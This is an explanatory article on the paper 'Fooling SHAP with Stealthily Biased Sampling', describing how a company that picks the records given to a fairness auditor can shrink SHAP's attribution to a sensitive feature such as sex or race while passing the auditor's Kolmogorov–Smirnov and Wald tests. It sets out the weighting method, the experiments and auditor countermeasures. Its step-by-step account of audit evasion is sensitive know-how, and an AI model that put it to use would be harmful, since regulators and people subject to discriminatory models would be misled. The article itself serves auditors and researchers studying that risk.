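# "Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling": how a chosen data sample can mislead a fairness audit

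## How a SHAP fairness audit works

*Fooling SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, ICLR 2023), which also circulates as *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, describes a way to mislead a fairness audit without changing the audited model. SHAP is a widely used method and software library that divides a model's prediction among its input features. A sensitive feature is an input, such as sex or race, on which the model should not explicitly rely. Laberge and colleagues found that a company that chooses which data points the auditor receives can make SHAP understate the model's reliance on a sensitive feature by up to 90% on real datasets, while the auditor's statistical tests fail to detect the choice.

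Fairness audits often start from a gap between groups. The demographic parity difference is the average model output for one group minus the average for the other. If women get an average score of 0.2 and men 0.8, the difference is −0.6. This figure doesn't show which inputs produced the gap, so an auditor might use SHAP, which splits the figure into one amount per input. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) reports that guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggests letting insurers deploy complex AI systems on condition that they also use explanation tools such as Shapley values, with the limits of those tools in mind.

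### Dividing one difference between two people

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953, in cooperative game theory, as a rule for dividing a team's earnings among its players. SHAP treats the input features as the players and divides the difference between two predictions among them. The first prediction is for a foreground point x, a person whose score the auditor wants to explain. The second is for a background point z, a person with whom the auditor compares x.

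The calculation starts with z's record and replaces its feature values with x's, one at a time. After each replacement, the model f scores the resulting record, and the calculation attributes the change in score to the feature just replaced. That change can depend on which features were replaced earlier, so the calculation averages each feature's changes over every possible ordering. The average for feature i is its local Shapley value, φᵢ(x, z). Every ordering begins at z and ends at x, so the local Shapley values of all the features add up to f(x) − f(z).

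This example uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic. A model has two inputs, sex (0 for a woman, 1 for a man) and type (A or B). Its outputs are f(1,A) = f(1,B) = 0.8 for men, and f(0,A) = 0.8 and f(0,B) = 0.2 for women. All women in the data are type B, while half the men are type A and half are type B. The table compares a woman with each kind of man, and the arrows show how the model's output changes from the man's record to hers.

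| Background point | Sex replaced first | Type replaced first | Local value of sex | Local value of type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A man | 0.8 → 0.8 → 0.2 | 0.8 → 0.8 → 0.2 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Type B man | 0.8 → 0.2 → 0.2 | 0.8 → 0.8 → 0.2 | −0.60 | 0.00 |

In the comparison with the type A man, the whole drop of 0.6 is attributed to whichever feature changes second, so each feature gets half of it on average. The type B man's record differs only in sex, so the whole difference in output is attributed to sex.

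One of the hybrids in the first row is a type A woman. The data contain no such person, but the model's score for her still affects the Shapley values. If f(0,A) were 0.2 instead of 0.8, sex would receive the full −0.60 in the comparison with the type A man too, although no real person's score would have changed. Shapley values that break the correlations between features in this way are called "interventional", and most methods in the SHAP library produce them. An auditor needs to query the model to compute them, because a list of scores for real people does not include the hybrids' scores.

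### From pairs of people to groups

The global Shapley value of a feature, Φᵢ, is the average of its local values over all pairs of a foreground point and a background point. In a fairness audit, the foreground is one group and the background is the other. With women in the foreground and men in the background, sex in the constructed example has a global value of −0.45, the average of −0.30 and −0.60, and type has a global value of −0.15. These sum to −0.60, which equals the demographic parity difference, 0.2 − 0.8.

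That agreement holds for any model. For each pair, the local values sum to f(x) − f(z), so the global values, which are averaged over all pairs, sum to the foreground's average output minus the background's. The absolute size of a feature's global value is called its attribution amplitude. In this example, the amplitude for sex is 0.45.

Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) earlier used Shapley values to split the demographic parity difference among features in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, and the SHAP library's tutorial, *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, describes a similar method. Both compare every person with a background from the whole population, then subtract one group's average attribution from the other's. On complete data, this gives each feature the same figure as comparing women with men directly, because swapping the person being explained (x) with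 the background person (z) reverses the sign of a local Shapley value, so comparisons within the same group cancel out in the average.

Researchers are still developing these decompositions. In *Shapley meets Rawls*, Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026) split the outcome between groups first and then split each group's share among the features. Their version can distinguish a feature that helps both sexes unequally from one that helps men and hurts women, which is impossible with only a single number for each feature's contribution to the gap.

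Begley and colleagues found it reassuring that nobody can reduce the total of the entries without reducing the disparity itself. But different entries can have the same total. In the constructed example, −0.05 for sex and −0.55 for type would also add up to −0.60, so an auditor who checked only the total would accept them.

### The audit, step by step

Laberge and colleagues examine a scenario in which an auditor has to decide whether a company's model discriminates. The company wants to deploy the model, and treats both the model and its dataset as confidential.

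1. The auditor asks for the model's output for everyone in the dataset, sorted by group. The company can agree without disclosing any feature except the sensitive one. The auditor now knows the full distribution of scores in each group, but has seen nobody's record.
2. From these lists the auditor computes the demographic parity difference and finds a disparity. Both sides know its size, and since the lists are complete, sampling error cannot account for it.
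3. The company answers that legitimate features, which happen to correlate with the sensitive one, explain the disparity. The company has every record and can test this claim privately. The auditor cannot test it yet.
4. The auditor asks for M full records from each group, plus the ability to submit any record to the model and read off the score. The company picks the records. The auditor now sees all the features of 2M people and can score any hybrid of them, but has no view of the features of anyone left out.
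5. The auditor runs SHAP with one sample as foreground and the other as background. If the sensitive feature gets a large share of the disparity, the company's answer fails. If it gets a small one, the company can argue for deployment in spite of the gap.

The company's knowledge advantage over the auditor is greatest at step 4. The company has the full data and the model, so it can run SHAP on any selection of records and see the result before sending them. The auditor can check whether the sampled scores resemble the complete score lists from step 1, but it has no complete data to compare the other features against. It relies on the company to provide an honest sample, meaning one drawn uniformly at random from a group's full data.

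### What a small attribution can establish

The company's defence at step 3 depends on the difference between explicit and indirect reliance. Laberge and colleagues illustrate it with simulated hiring for a job that requires carrying heavy objects. Sex influences height and muscle mass, and past hiring decisions depended only on those two traits. Any model that fits such data will favour men to some degree. If a model uses only height and muscle mass, changing the sex entry in an applicant's record with everything else held fixed does not change the score, so sex has a local Shapley value of zero in every pair. The model still relies on sex indirectly, through traits that the company can defend as relevant to the job.

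SHAP would give the same attributions if the traits had nothing to do with the job. It would also give sex an attribution of zero in a model that scored applicants for an accounting job only on their height. SHAP can show which inputs contribute to the disparity, but judging whether those inputs are acceptable grounds for a decision requires knowledge of the job and the law.

Begley and colleagues demonstrated the problem on the Adult dataset, a set of US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They retrained a model with a penalty on the influence of sex until its output no longer depended on sex, and the attribution of sex fell to zero. Yet the new model made the same prediction as the old one on more than 98% of the test points, and the demographic parity difference only fell from 0.193 to 0.184. The new model relied more heavily on the marital status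 and relationship features instead. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) uses the term "correlation laundering" for cases like this, where proxy features absorb the attribution that would otherwise fall on the protected one.

Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari (2026) report a similar but rougher result on the same dataset in *FairLint-DL*. In the neural network they trained, race had a SHAP importance of 0.010, against 0.891 for education, yet the demographic parity ratio across racial groups was 0.564, where 1 would mean equal rates of favourable predictions. They suspect that other attributes act as proxies for race. However, their tool splits every attribute into two groups, which they admit works poorly for features with several categories, and race has five values in this dataset. Their importance score also measures how much race contributes to predictions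 in general, not how much it contributes to the gap between groups.

How much disparity SHAP attributes to a sensitive feature can depend on whether the modeller included that feature as an input. In a simulated lending model from the SHAP tutorial, the training labels under-report women's defaults, and one input, a "brand X purchase score", correlates with sex. When sex is not an input, SHAP attributes the resulting disparity to the purchase score. When sex is added as an input, SHAP attributes that part of the disparity to sex instead. In another of the tutorial's simulations, SHAP attributes the disparity to reported income, but the attribution doesn't show whether women earn less or their income is under-reported.

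A large global value for sex is therefore more conclusive than a value near zero. A value of −0.45, computed on complete data, means that the model's score changes when sex alone changes, and the company would have to explain why. A value near zero does not rule out indirect discrimination. It does not fully rule out explicit reliance on sex either, because positive local values in some pairs can offset negative ones in others.

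### Why a sample seems reasonable

Privacy is the company's first reason to send only a sample. The scores at step 1 reveal little about anyone, but a full record may include a person's income, marital status or criminal history. Sharing a few hundred such records is easier to justify than sharing all of them, and an auditor who doesn't want to store sensitive data may also prefer a sample.

Sampling also reduces the amount of computation. Two groups of 10,000 people make 100 million pairs, while samples of 200 people per group make 40,000. With ten features, each pair has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of the two records, and every further feature doubles that number. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues call this exponential growth the main limitation of the Shapley value. SHAP's TreeExplainer uses a faster algorithm for models built from decision trees, but its running time still grows in proportion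 to the size of the background data when the auditor supplies it.

Sampling loses little accuracy if the records are drawn at random. The estimate from M records per group is right on average, and its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√M. In the constructed example, a random sample of 100 men would give sex an attribution between about −0.48 and −0.42 roughly 95% of the time, which is close enough to the true −0.45 for practical purposes.

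SHAP's defaults also make small samples look ordinary. Laberge and colleagues note that its explainers subsample any background larger than 100 rows. The current documentation confirms this for the library's standard handling of tabular data, where `Independent`, the component that fills in background values, has a default `max_samples` of 100. SHAP's sampling function has drawn rows without replacement since version 0.42, with a fixed random seed unless the user changes it. Users can raise the limit, and the maintainers describe 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 background rows as reasonable choices. For TreeExplainer, they recommend 100 to 1,000 random rows. TreeExplainer also has a mode that needs no background data, because it uses the counts of training examples that went down each path of the trees.

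An auditor may not notice the reduction. Version 0.52.0, released on 28 May 2026, added a log message for it, according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), but at the "INFO" level, which Python does not display by default. The library draws its random subsample from the rows the auditor has loaded, which in this audit are the rows the company picked.

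## How a chosen sample hides reliance on a sensitive feature

The auditor averages the local Shapley values of sex over all M² pairs of a sampled woman and a sampled man. The result is the same if the auditor first averages over the women for each man, then averages those figures over the men. The first step gives each man one coefficient, the attribution sex would get if he were the only person in the background. The global value of sex is the plain average of these coefficients, so it depends on which men are in the sample, and Laberge and colleagues base their attack on this dependence.

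### Reweighting the background

The company can compute the coefficient of every man in its dataset. Write cⱼ for the coefficient of man j, and N for the number of men. In an honest sample each man has the same chance, 1/N, of filling any given place, and the average settles near (c₁ + … + c_N)/N. If the company instead draws man j with probability ωⱼ, the average settles near

ω₁c₁ + ω₂c₂ + … + ω_N c_N

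For a fixed sample of women, the auditor's estimate converges in probability to the weighted sum as M grows (Proposition 4.1). With the women fixed, the estimate is an average of M independent draws from the list of coefficients, so it approaches its expected value by the weak law of large numbers. A larger sample therefore brings the estimate closer to the figure the company chose, and does not correct it.

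The company chooses which records go into the sample but does not alter the model, the SHAP calculation or any person's record. An auditor who reruns SHAP on the same sample will get the same misleading attribution, so reproducing the company's result is no evidence that it is right.

The attack manipulates only the men's sample, so the auditor has no manipulation to find in the women's sample, which is the foreground. This also simplifies the mathematics, because the attribution of sex is then a linear function of the men's weights. Reweighting both groups at once would multiply the women's weights by the men's and make the best weights harder to compute.

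The company can move the weighted average only between the smallest and largest coefficients. If a model adds a fixed bonus to every man's score, sex has the same local value in every pair, so all the coefficients are equal and reweighting changes nothing. The attack therefore needs a model in which the effect of sex depends on a person's other features. It works best when some men have coefficients near zero or of the opposite sign to the rest.

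SHAP scores depend on the background data even when the analyst is honest. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) lists the choice of background data among the reasons repeated runs of SHAP can give different explanations of one prediction by one model. *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning* (Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues, 2024) treats a feature's SHAP score as a function of the assumed distribution of the data. One of its examples is a model with three yes-or-no inputs. If the third input is "yes" for three-quarters of the population, its score is 0.25, the highest of the three. If it is "yes" for one-quarter, its score is about 0.08, the lowest. The model and the person whose prediction SHAP explains are the same in both cases.

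### The two-input example with a chosen sample

In the constructed example, the women are identical, so a man's coefficient is his local value for sex, which is −0.30 for type A men and −0.60 for type B men. Suppose the company sends only type A men.

| | All men | Type A men only |
|---|---|---|
| Global value of sex | −0.45 | −0.30 |
| Global value of type | −0.15 | −0.30 |
| Sum of the two | −0.60 | −0.60 |
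| Output for every man | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In the chosen sample, every woman is type B and every man is type A. Sex and type always differ together, so SHAP splits the gap of 0.6 equally between them. The sample leaves out the type B men, who differ from the women only in sex and would have shown how much sex matters by itself. The company can now say that type accounts for half of the disparity, although it accounts for a quarter on the complete data.

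The auditor's other figures are all consistent with this version. The attributions add up to the demographic parity difference, and every man in the sample has the same score as the men on the complete list. An auditor who knew that half the company's men are type B would spot the problem at once, but the list contains only scores.

A confidence interval would not help either. Sex has a local value of −0.30 in every pair, so the auditor would estimate a standard error of zero and conclude that the sample is large enough. Laberge (2024), in *Trustworthy Additive Explanations of Machine Learning Models through Increased Alignment*, points out that such intervals assume every record had an equal chance of selection. They measure only the error from random sampling, so they can't reveal deliberate selection.

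### Why redrawing honest samples is not enough

As a simpler approach, a company could draw many random samples of men, run SHAP on each, and send the auditor the one that gives sex the smallest attribution. Laberge and colleagues call this "brute force" and explain that it achieves little because estimates from random samples cluster tightly around the true global value.

The standard error of an honest estimate is √((σ_F² + σ_B²)/M). σ_F is the standard deviation of the attribution across foreground people, after averaging over the background, and σ_B is the same with the two groups swapped. (The interval in the paper's appendix has an extra 2 in the denominator, which makes it half as wide as its theorem implies.) In the example, σ_F is zero because the women are identical, and σ_B is 0.15. With M = 200, the standard error is 0.15/√200, or about 0.011.

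The company wants −0.30, which is 0.15 away from the true value, or about 14 standard errors. To get it from an honest draw, the company would have to draw a type A man 200 times in a row, which has a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁰. The best of a million honest samples would typically give sex a value of about −0.40, and the best of a billion about −0.39. Searching is even less likely to work with larger samples, because the standard error shrinks. With unequal weights, the company gets −0.30 on the first draw.

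### Choosing the weights

The example is unusually convenient for the company, because all men have the same score. On real data, the men with the smallest coefficients will often have different scores from the rest. If the company sent only those men, their scores would stand out against the complete list. Laberge and colleagues therefore choose the weights with an objective that has two parts:

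minimise β · (ω₁c₁ + … + ω_N c_N) + λ · W(honest, reweighted)

The factor β is +1 or −1, whichever makes the honest attribution positive, so the first part pushes the attribution toward a smaller amplitude. W is the Wasserstein distance between the men's model outputs under equal weights and under the new weights. It is the least total "mass times distance" needed to turn one distribution into the other. For instance, moving 10% of the weight from men who score 0.8 to men who score 0.6 adds 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 to W. Moving weight between two men with the same score adds nothing, however much they differ in age, job or income.

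The number λ sets how heavily the penalty counts against a reduction in amplitude. Suppose one man has a coefficient of −0.60 and a score of 0.8, and another has −0.30 and 0.7. Each unit of weight moved from the first man to the second lowers the amplitude by 0.30 and adds 0.1λ to the penalty, so the move is worthwhile if λ is below 3. With a high λ, the weights stay almost equal except where men with similar scores have different coefficients, and the attribution may fall only a little. Lowering λ reduces the attribution further, but the sample's scores then differ more from those in the complete list, and the auditor is more likely to notice.

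The penalty also limits how much the total of the attributions can change. The averages of two distributions can't differ by more than the Wasserstein distance between them. So if W is small, the men's average output barely changes, and the gap between the groups, which SHAP divides among the features, barely changes either. Whatever share sex loses must go to other features, as it went to type in the example.

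Finding the best weights is a minimum-cost flow problem, where the goal is to send a fixed amount of material through a network of pipes at the lowest total cost. The network has a source, a sink and, between them, two copies of the list of men.

1. N units leave the source and enter the first copy of the list. The amount that reaches man j is his new weight times N, and each unit costs βcⱼ.
2. The units then cross to the second copy. Each unit that goes from man j to man i costs λ times the difference between their scores.
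3. Exactly one unit leaves each man in the second copy for the sink. These equal amounts represent the honest weights.

The total cost is N times the objective, so the flow with the lowest total cost gives the best weights. Standard algorithms find this flow in time roughly proportional to N^2.5. That is slow for tens of thousands of people, so for their two larger datasets Laberge and colleagues solved the problem on five random subsets of 2,000 people and averaged the weights.

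The company's problem is easier than one studied by Cifuentes and colleagues, who asked whether a SHAP score could exceed a given threshold for at least one member of a set of distributions with independent features. They proved that this question is NP-complete even for decision trees, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. The company only has to reweight a fixed list of real people, and both the attribution and the penalty for moving weight are linear.

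The same method can target several features at once. An auditor of the Adult census data might also treat marital status and relationship as sensitive, because they carry information about sex. The company replaces each man's coefficient with the sum of his coefficients for all three features, each multiplied by its own β. Minimising the sum does not guarantee that every term falls, so the attribution of one sensitive feature may stay the same while those of the others shrink.

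### The auditor's two tests

Laberge and colleagues give the auditor two statistical tests for comparing the sampled scores with the complete lists. Both tests assume that the company sampled at random, and the auditor rejects that assumption if the sampled scores would be too unlikely under it.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares whole distributions. The auditor draws M scores at random from the complete list for a group and compares them with the M scores from the company's sample. For every possible score, the auditor calculates the share of each set at or below it. The test statistic is the largest difference between the two shares.

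In the Wald test, the auditor subtracts the average of the complete list from the average of the company's sample and divides the difference by σ/√M, where σ is the standard deviation of the complete list. For an honest sample, the result approximately follows a standard normal distribution.

The auditor runs two tests on each of two groups, which gives four chances of a false alarm. The auditor therefore runs each test at 1.25%, a Bonferroni correction that keeps the overall rate at or below 5%. Under the standard formulas with M = 200, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then rejects a sample only if the largest difference in shares exceeds about 0.16. This threshold would fall to about 0.11 if the auditor compared the company's sample directly with the complete list instead of with a random draw from it. If the scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.3, the Wald test rejects only when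 the average is off by more than about 0.05. In the constructed example, both differences are exactly zero.

The company is assumed to know these tests, and it uses them to prepare the sample. For each value of λ, from high to low, it computes the weights, draws 100 samples and runs the auditor's tests on each one. It keeps the weights that give the smallest amplitude while the detection rate stays under a chosen limit, which Laberge and colleagues set at 10% in an example on the Adult data. The auditor's random comparison scores are the only part of the procedure that the company cannot reproduce in advance, but testing 100 samples gives it a good idea of how they will turn out. The company can also test the final sample before sending it, and draw another if it fails.

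The 5% rate is how often an honest company would fail. It doesn't measure how often a dishonest company would pass, and a company that has screened its sample with the same tests will pass nearly every time. Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) make the same assumption about the audited company in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* and consider it legally reasonable.

### The earlier attack on the fairness metric

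Several earlier attacks on feature attributions altered the model. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, list these separately from attacks on the data, such as biased sampling. Stealthily biased sampling comes from *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019), which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2020. Hara also co-wrote *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*.

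Fukuchi and colleagues faked the fairness metric itself. In their scenario, a decision-maker publishes a sample of its data and decisions as proof of fairness, and anyone can compute the demographic parity difference from it. The decision-maker sets how many approved and rejected people from each group to include, so that both groups have the same approval rate. Within those quotas, it chooses people so that the sample's features are as close as possible to those of the full data in Wasserstein distance. Choosing this sample is also a minimum-cost flow problem.

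In one simulation of loan decisions, incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The lender approves members of the favoured group with incomes above 0.3 and everyone else with incomes above 0.5, so the approval rates are 70% and 50%. The lender then publishes data on 200 of 1,000 applicants, chosen with a target approval rate of 60% in both groups. A detector who has the incomes and groups of 200 other applicants checks the published set with Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests and rejects it about 5% of the time, the same rate as for an honest sample.

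Other target rates were riskier. Income and group fully determine the decision here, so the lender cannot change the approval rates without also changing the incomes in the sample. When Fukuchi and colleagues made the approvals partly random, any target between 25% and 95% was safe, because the lender could choose between people with similar incomes but different decisions. The attack on SHAP likewise chooses between people with similar scores but different coefficients.

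Fukuchi and colleagues also proved a limit on detection. They imagine a game in which a coin toss decides whether the detector receives an honest or a biased sample, and the detector has to say which it is. The detector's advantage is the difference between its chance of being right and ½. For an ideal detector who knows the true distribution and relies on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, they show that

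advantage ≤ (K/C)^(1/s) · W + a term that vanishes as K grows

Here K is the sample size, W is the Wasserstein distance between honest and biased samples, and C and s are constants that describe the data. As the decision-maker reduces W, this detector's performance gets closer to chance.

The proof assumes the data is "flat", meaning that the share of it within a distance ε of any point is at most (ε/C)^s. A normal distribution satisfies this, but a feature such as marital status does not, because many people have exactly the same value and so the share stays large however small ε becomes. The bound also grows with the sample size K, and an advantage can never exceed ½, so for large samples the bound is informative only if W is very small.

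Fukuchi and colleagues conclude that any realistic detector, who has less information than the ideal one, would do worse. That follows only for detectors who use the same statistic. Lafargue and colleagues gave a supervisory authority the full data and seven different tests, some of which covered the features as well as the decisions. They measured fairness as the approval rate of the less favoured group divided by that of the other, with 0.8 as the usual minimum. On the Adult data, the true ratio was 0.30. The best sample that passed all seven tests reached 0.54 when it contained a tenth of the data and 0.42 when it contained a fifth, so a company could secretly improve its ratio but not reach the minimum. On three of the other six datasets, the best undetected samples with a tenth of the data exceeded 0.8, and on a set of simulated bank account applications the ratio rose from 0.35 to 1.

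Unlike this earlier work, the attack on SHAP leaves the demographic parity difference unchanged, since the auditor has already computed it from complete lists of scores, and changes only how SHAP divides it among the features. Laberge and colleagues also measure the Wasserstein distance on model outputs, rather than on features as Fukuchi and colleagues did. This suits an auditor who can check only outputs, and it gives the company more samples to choose from, because swapping people with equal scores does not change the distance. The features in the sample can therefore differ greatly from those in the full data, as in the example, where the sample left out every type B man. The theorem of Fukuchi and colleagues does not establish how well this version escapes detection, and Laberge and colleagues prove no equivalent for outputs, relying on experiments instead.

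## What the experiments found

Laberge and colleagues tried the attack on one simulated dataset and four public ones, playing both the company and the auditor. They compared the attack with two simpler methods, the brute-force search through random samples and a genetic algorithm that Baniecki and Biecek published in 2022.

### The simulated hiring test

The simulation models hiring for the heavy-lifting job from the audit scenario. It has 6,000 applicants, about half of them women, with body measurements based on a published study of muscle mass. On average, men are 177 cm tall and women 163 cm. Muscle mass increases with height, more steeply for men.

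In the simulated hiring decisions, nobody shorter than 160 cm got the job, which ruled out about a third of the women and fewer than 1% of the men. Above that height, the chance of getting the job rose with muscle mass and passed 50% at 28 kg. A man of average height and typical muscle mass for that height had about an 81% chance, compared with about 11% for his female counterpart. Overall, 73.3% of the men and 11.0% of the women got the job.

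The decisions depended only on height and muscle mass, so a model could predict them as well as possible without using sex. But the model in the experiment relied somewhat on sex, and the company had to hide that.

The company sent 100 records per group. Sampling with unequal weights gave sex a considerably smaller amplitude than either simpler method did, and the auditor's tests did not flag the sample. The genetic algorithm reduced the amplitude to about 0.05 without detection, but beyond 90 rounds the tests flagged its samples every time. Of the three methods, weighted sampling also produced the scores closest to those on the complete list.

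The tests are fairly weak at this sample size. Under the standard formula, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would reject a sample of 100 only if the largest difference in shares exceeded about 0.23, compared with 0.16 for a sample of 200.

### Four public datasets

The main study used 200 records per group and four datasets common in fairness research. COMPAS, named after a risk-scoring tool used in US courts, contains records of criminal offenders in Florida. Adult Income is the census dataset from the earlier examples. Marketing covers customers of a Portuguese bank. Each record in Communities and Crime describes a US community instead of a person.

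| Dataset | Records | What the model predicts | Groups (foreground / background) | Demographic parity difference | Median reduction in amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,150 | Reoffending within two years | African-American / Caucasian | −0.11 to −0.12 | about 90% |
| Adult Income | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Women / men | −0.19 to −0.20 | about 50% |
| Marketing | 41,175 | Opening a term deposit | Aged 30–60 / other ages | −0.10 to −0.11 | about 90% |
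| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | Violent crime below the median rate | Under 90% white / 90% or more | −0.50 to −0.54 | about 50% |

The demographic parity figures are averages for each type of model. A negative figure means that the foreground group gets lower scores. On COMPAS, a high score therefore presumably stands for not reoffending, which is the better outcome.

Laberge and colleagues trained neural networks, random forests and XGBoost models, the last two of which combine many decision trees. They trained one model of each type on each of five random splits of the data. With four datasets, that makes 60 models, the number given in the paper's text. But the paper's tables of accuracy and demographic parity include no neural networks for Marketing or Communities, which leaves 50.

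That gap exists because the exact calculation takes too much computation for Marketing, which has 20 features, and Communities, which has 98. The researchers instead used TreeExplainer on these two datasets, and it works only on tree-based models. They report 46 attacks and do not account for the other four. If those four failed, the typical reductions would be somewhat smaller than the published ones.

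The paper's abstract reports a decrease in amplitude of "up to" 90%. That was the best single result on Adult and on Communities, where the attack typically cut the amplitude by half. On COMPAS and Marketing, 90% was the median, so about half of the attacks did at least that well. Laberge and colleagues attribute some of the variation to luck, which they expect because the attack depends on the data. The company needs people with similar scores but different coefficients, and some datasets have more of them than others.

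The percentage reduction alone does not determine whether the auditor would reach a different verdict. Suppose the sensitive feature accounts for half of the disparity in both COMPAS and Communities. On COMPAS, a 90% reduction would lower the feature's attribution from about 0.055 to less than 0.006, which looks negligible. On Communities, a 50% reduction would lower it from about 0.26 to 0.13, which is still more than the whole disparity on COMPAS. The audit scenario sets no threshold for a "small" attribution, so a company with the Communities result might fail the audit despite a successful attack.

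Even a moderate reduction can change how a chart of attributions looks, though. In one attack on the Adult dataset, the attribution for sex went from second most negative to fifth. An auditor who focuses on the top few features could miss it.

The 46 attacks are also closer to four case studies with repetitions than to 46 separate tests, because models trained on different splits of one dataset share most of their training data. They support the claim that large reductions are possible on ordinary data, but are weaker evidence of how large a reduction to expect on a new dataset.

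### What "undetected" means in these results

Laberge and colleagues first checked how often the auditor's tests would wrongly flag an honest company. They drew honest samples 1,000 times and ran the tests at the 5% level. Across the datasets and model types, the false alarm rate was between 3.8% and 5.0%, as intended. The tests were therefore correctly calibrated, so a mistake in setting them up does not explain why the attack succeeded.

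The same tests consistently failed to detect the chosen samples. The procedure largely ensured this result, because the company had rehearsed the audit and kept only weights with a detection rate under 10%.

The informative result is therefore that the amplitude of the attributions typically fell by half or more under this restriction. It would hardly have changed if avoiding detection had required nearly equal weights. A failure rate just under 10% is about twice the rate for an honest company, a difference too small to detect in one audit.

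The experiments show only that the biased sampling goes undetected by these two tests, which compare scores and ignore the other features. The company did not try its sample on any other test beforehand.

### Why the genetic algorithm was easier to catch

The genetic algorithm also leaves the model alone and changes the background, but it edits the records themselves. It starts with a collection of candidate backgrounds and repeats three operations:

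1. Pairs of backgrounds exchange some of their feature values.
2. Some records receive small random changes.
3. The backgrounds that give the sensitive feature the smallest amplitude survive to the next round.

The first two operations ignore how features are related. A record might combine one person's age with another's work history, or end up with values that no real person has. On COMPAS in particular, many altered records lay outside the region where the real data lies. A model's scores for such records are unpredictable because its training data contained nothing similar.

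The third operation rewards only a small amplitude. Nothing in the objective keeps the new scores close to the old ones, so the distribution of scores drifts over the rounds. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Wald tests are designed to detect such drift, and on Marketing and Communities they quickly flagged the altered data for both random forests and XGBoost. Laberge and colleagues suspect that the large number of features made realistic changes harder to find.

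On Adult, the tests flagged the genetic algorithm less often, but its reductions were also smaller, reaching about 15% at most even after two and a half hours. The search for weights took 30 to 180 seconds across the datasets. Brute force, limited to the same time, also produced smaller reductions than the weighted sampling on every dataset.

The weighted sampling avoids both weaknesses, since every record describes a real person or community and the Wasserstein penalty limits the change in scores. The comparison is somewhat uneven, however, because Laberge and colleagues designed their method to pass these particular tests, while the genetic algorithm was not designed to. A version of it with a similar penalty might have gone undetected for longer. Its failure still shows that the auditor's tests can catch a careless manipulation, which the false alarm rates alone could not show.

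### Limits of the experiments

Every audit in the main study compared two groups. To form them, the researchers split the bank's customers into those aged 30 to 60 and everyone else, and split communities at a threshold of 90% white residents. An audit of race with five categories would need several comparisons, and the study did not test whether one chosen background sample could hide the model's reliance on race in all of them.

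Laberge and colleagues also report preliminary results on hiding three related sensitive features at once, namely sex, relationship and marital status. They attacked three random forests and three XGBoost models trained on Adult. All three features had large negative attributions before the attack. In every case the attack considerably reduced the size of two of these attributions, while the third stayed about the same or became slightly more negative. An auditor who examined all three features would still have seen one large attribution, so the attack was less effective than against sex alone.

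The attack applies only to interventional Shapley values, but most methods in the SHAP library produce these, so the restriction excludes few ordinary audits. The researchers left for later work an attack on observational Shapley values, which replace a removed feature with values typical of people who share the remaining features. They also left other fairness metrics for later, such as equal opportunity, which compares the groups only among people who actually had the favourable outcome.

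The researchers attacked both neural networks and tree-based models on COMPAS and Adult, where the exact calculation was feasible. The experiments on Marketing and Communities did not include neural networks. This leaves a gap in the evidence, but it does not suggest that neural networks resist the attack.

A company would need to do some programming to carry out the attack. It needs the local Shapley values for individual pairs to calculate the coefficients, and SHAP's ordinary interface did not give access to them. Laberge and colleagues modified the library's exact explainer to store these values and wrote their own version of TreeExplainer. They published the code for their experiments, which a company could build on.

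### Larger datasets

For Adult and Marketing, Laberge and colleagues averaged the weights from five random subsets of 2,000 people, a shortcut Fukuchi and colleagues had used earlier. Computing weights for a full list of 32,000 people would take about 1,000 times as long as for one subset. Anyone who is in none of the five subsets gets a weight of zero, and the averaged weights are generally not the best possible for the full list. A company with a faster algorithm might therefore achieve larger reductions on these two datasets than the study did.

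The original sampling method, which fakes the fairness metric, has the same difficulty with large datasets. Lafargue and colleagues compared it with their own methods only on the Adult dataset, because experiments on larger datasets did not finish in a reasonable time. They also found that samples designed to look perfectly fair often failed their statistical tests, so they gradually relaxed the fairness target until the samples passed.

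*Fast Stealthily Biased Sampling Using Sliced Wasserstein Distance* (Yamamoto and Hara, 2025) removed much of this obstacle. Its method, FastSBS, replaces the Wasserstein distance with a sliced version, which projects the data onto many lines and compares the distributions along each line. This requires little more than sorting. FastSBS improves the weights in small steps, and the time per step grows almost in proportion to the size of the dataset.

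Yamamoto and Hara found that, on large datasets, FastSBS was about ten times faster than the original method and produced manipulated samples of similar quality. They conclude that auditors should consider that a benchmark dataset of any size may have been manipulated. However, FastSBS fakes a fairness metric and does not target SHAP values.

Slicing is less necessary for the attack on SHAP, because the attack measures distance using model outputs, which already lie on a single line. A company could sort the men by score and write the penalty as a sum over neighbouring scores, instead of over every pair of men as Laberge and colleagues did. For 32,000 men, that would replace about a billion pairs with 32,000 terms. The subsets of 2,000 were therefore a limitation of this implementation, and an auditor can't rely on a large dataset to protect against the attack.

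## What an auditor must control

Laberge and colleagues advise auditors to be sceptical of SHAP results, even when auditors can reproduce them from data the company supplies. This goes beyond the earlier advice not to rely on reported attributions alone.

The auditor must control the data, because distrusting small attributions is not enough to reach a verdict. An honest company whose model ignores sex would also report a small attribution, and an auditor who distrusts every small attribution could never clear that company. Laberge and colleagues do not go as far as saying that the auditor must control the data, but their mathematics supports it. If the auditor draws the sample, every record has the same weight again, and the estimate settles near the true global value.

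### Choosing the rows

The auditor can number the entries in the score lists it already holds, draw 200 numbers per group at random and ask for the corresponding full records. It can then submit each record to the model and check the result against the listed score. Laberge and colleagues did not test this safeguard, so the case for it is inferred from their scenario.

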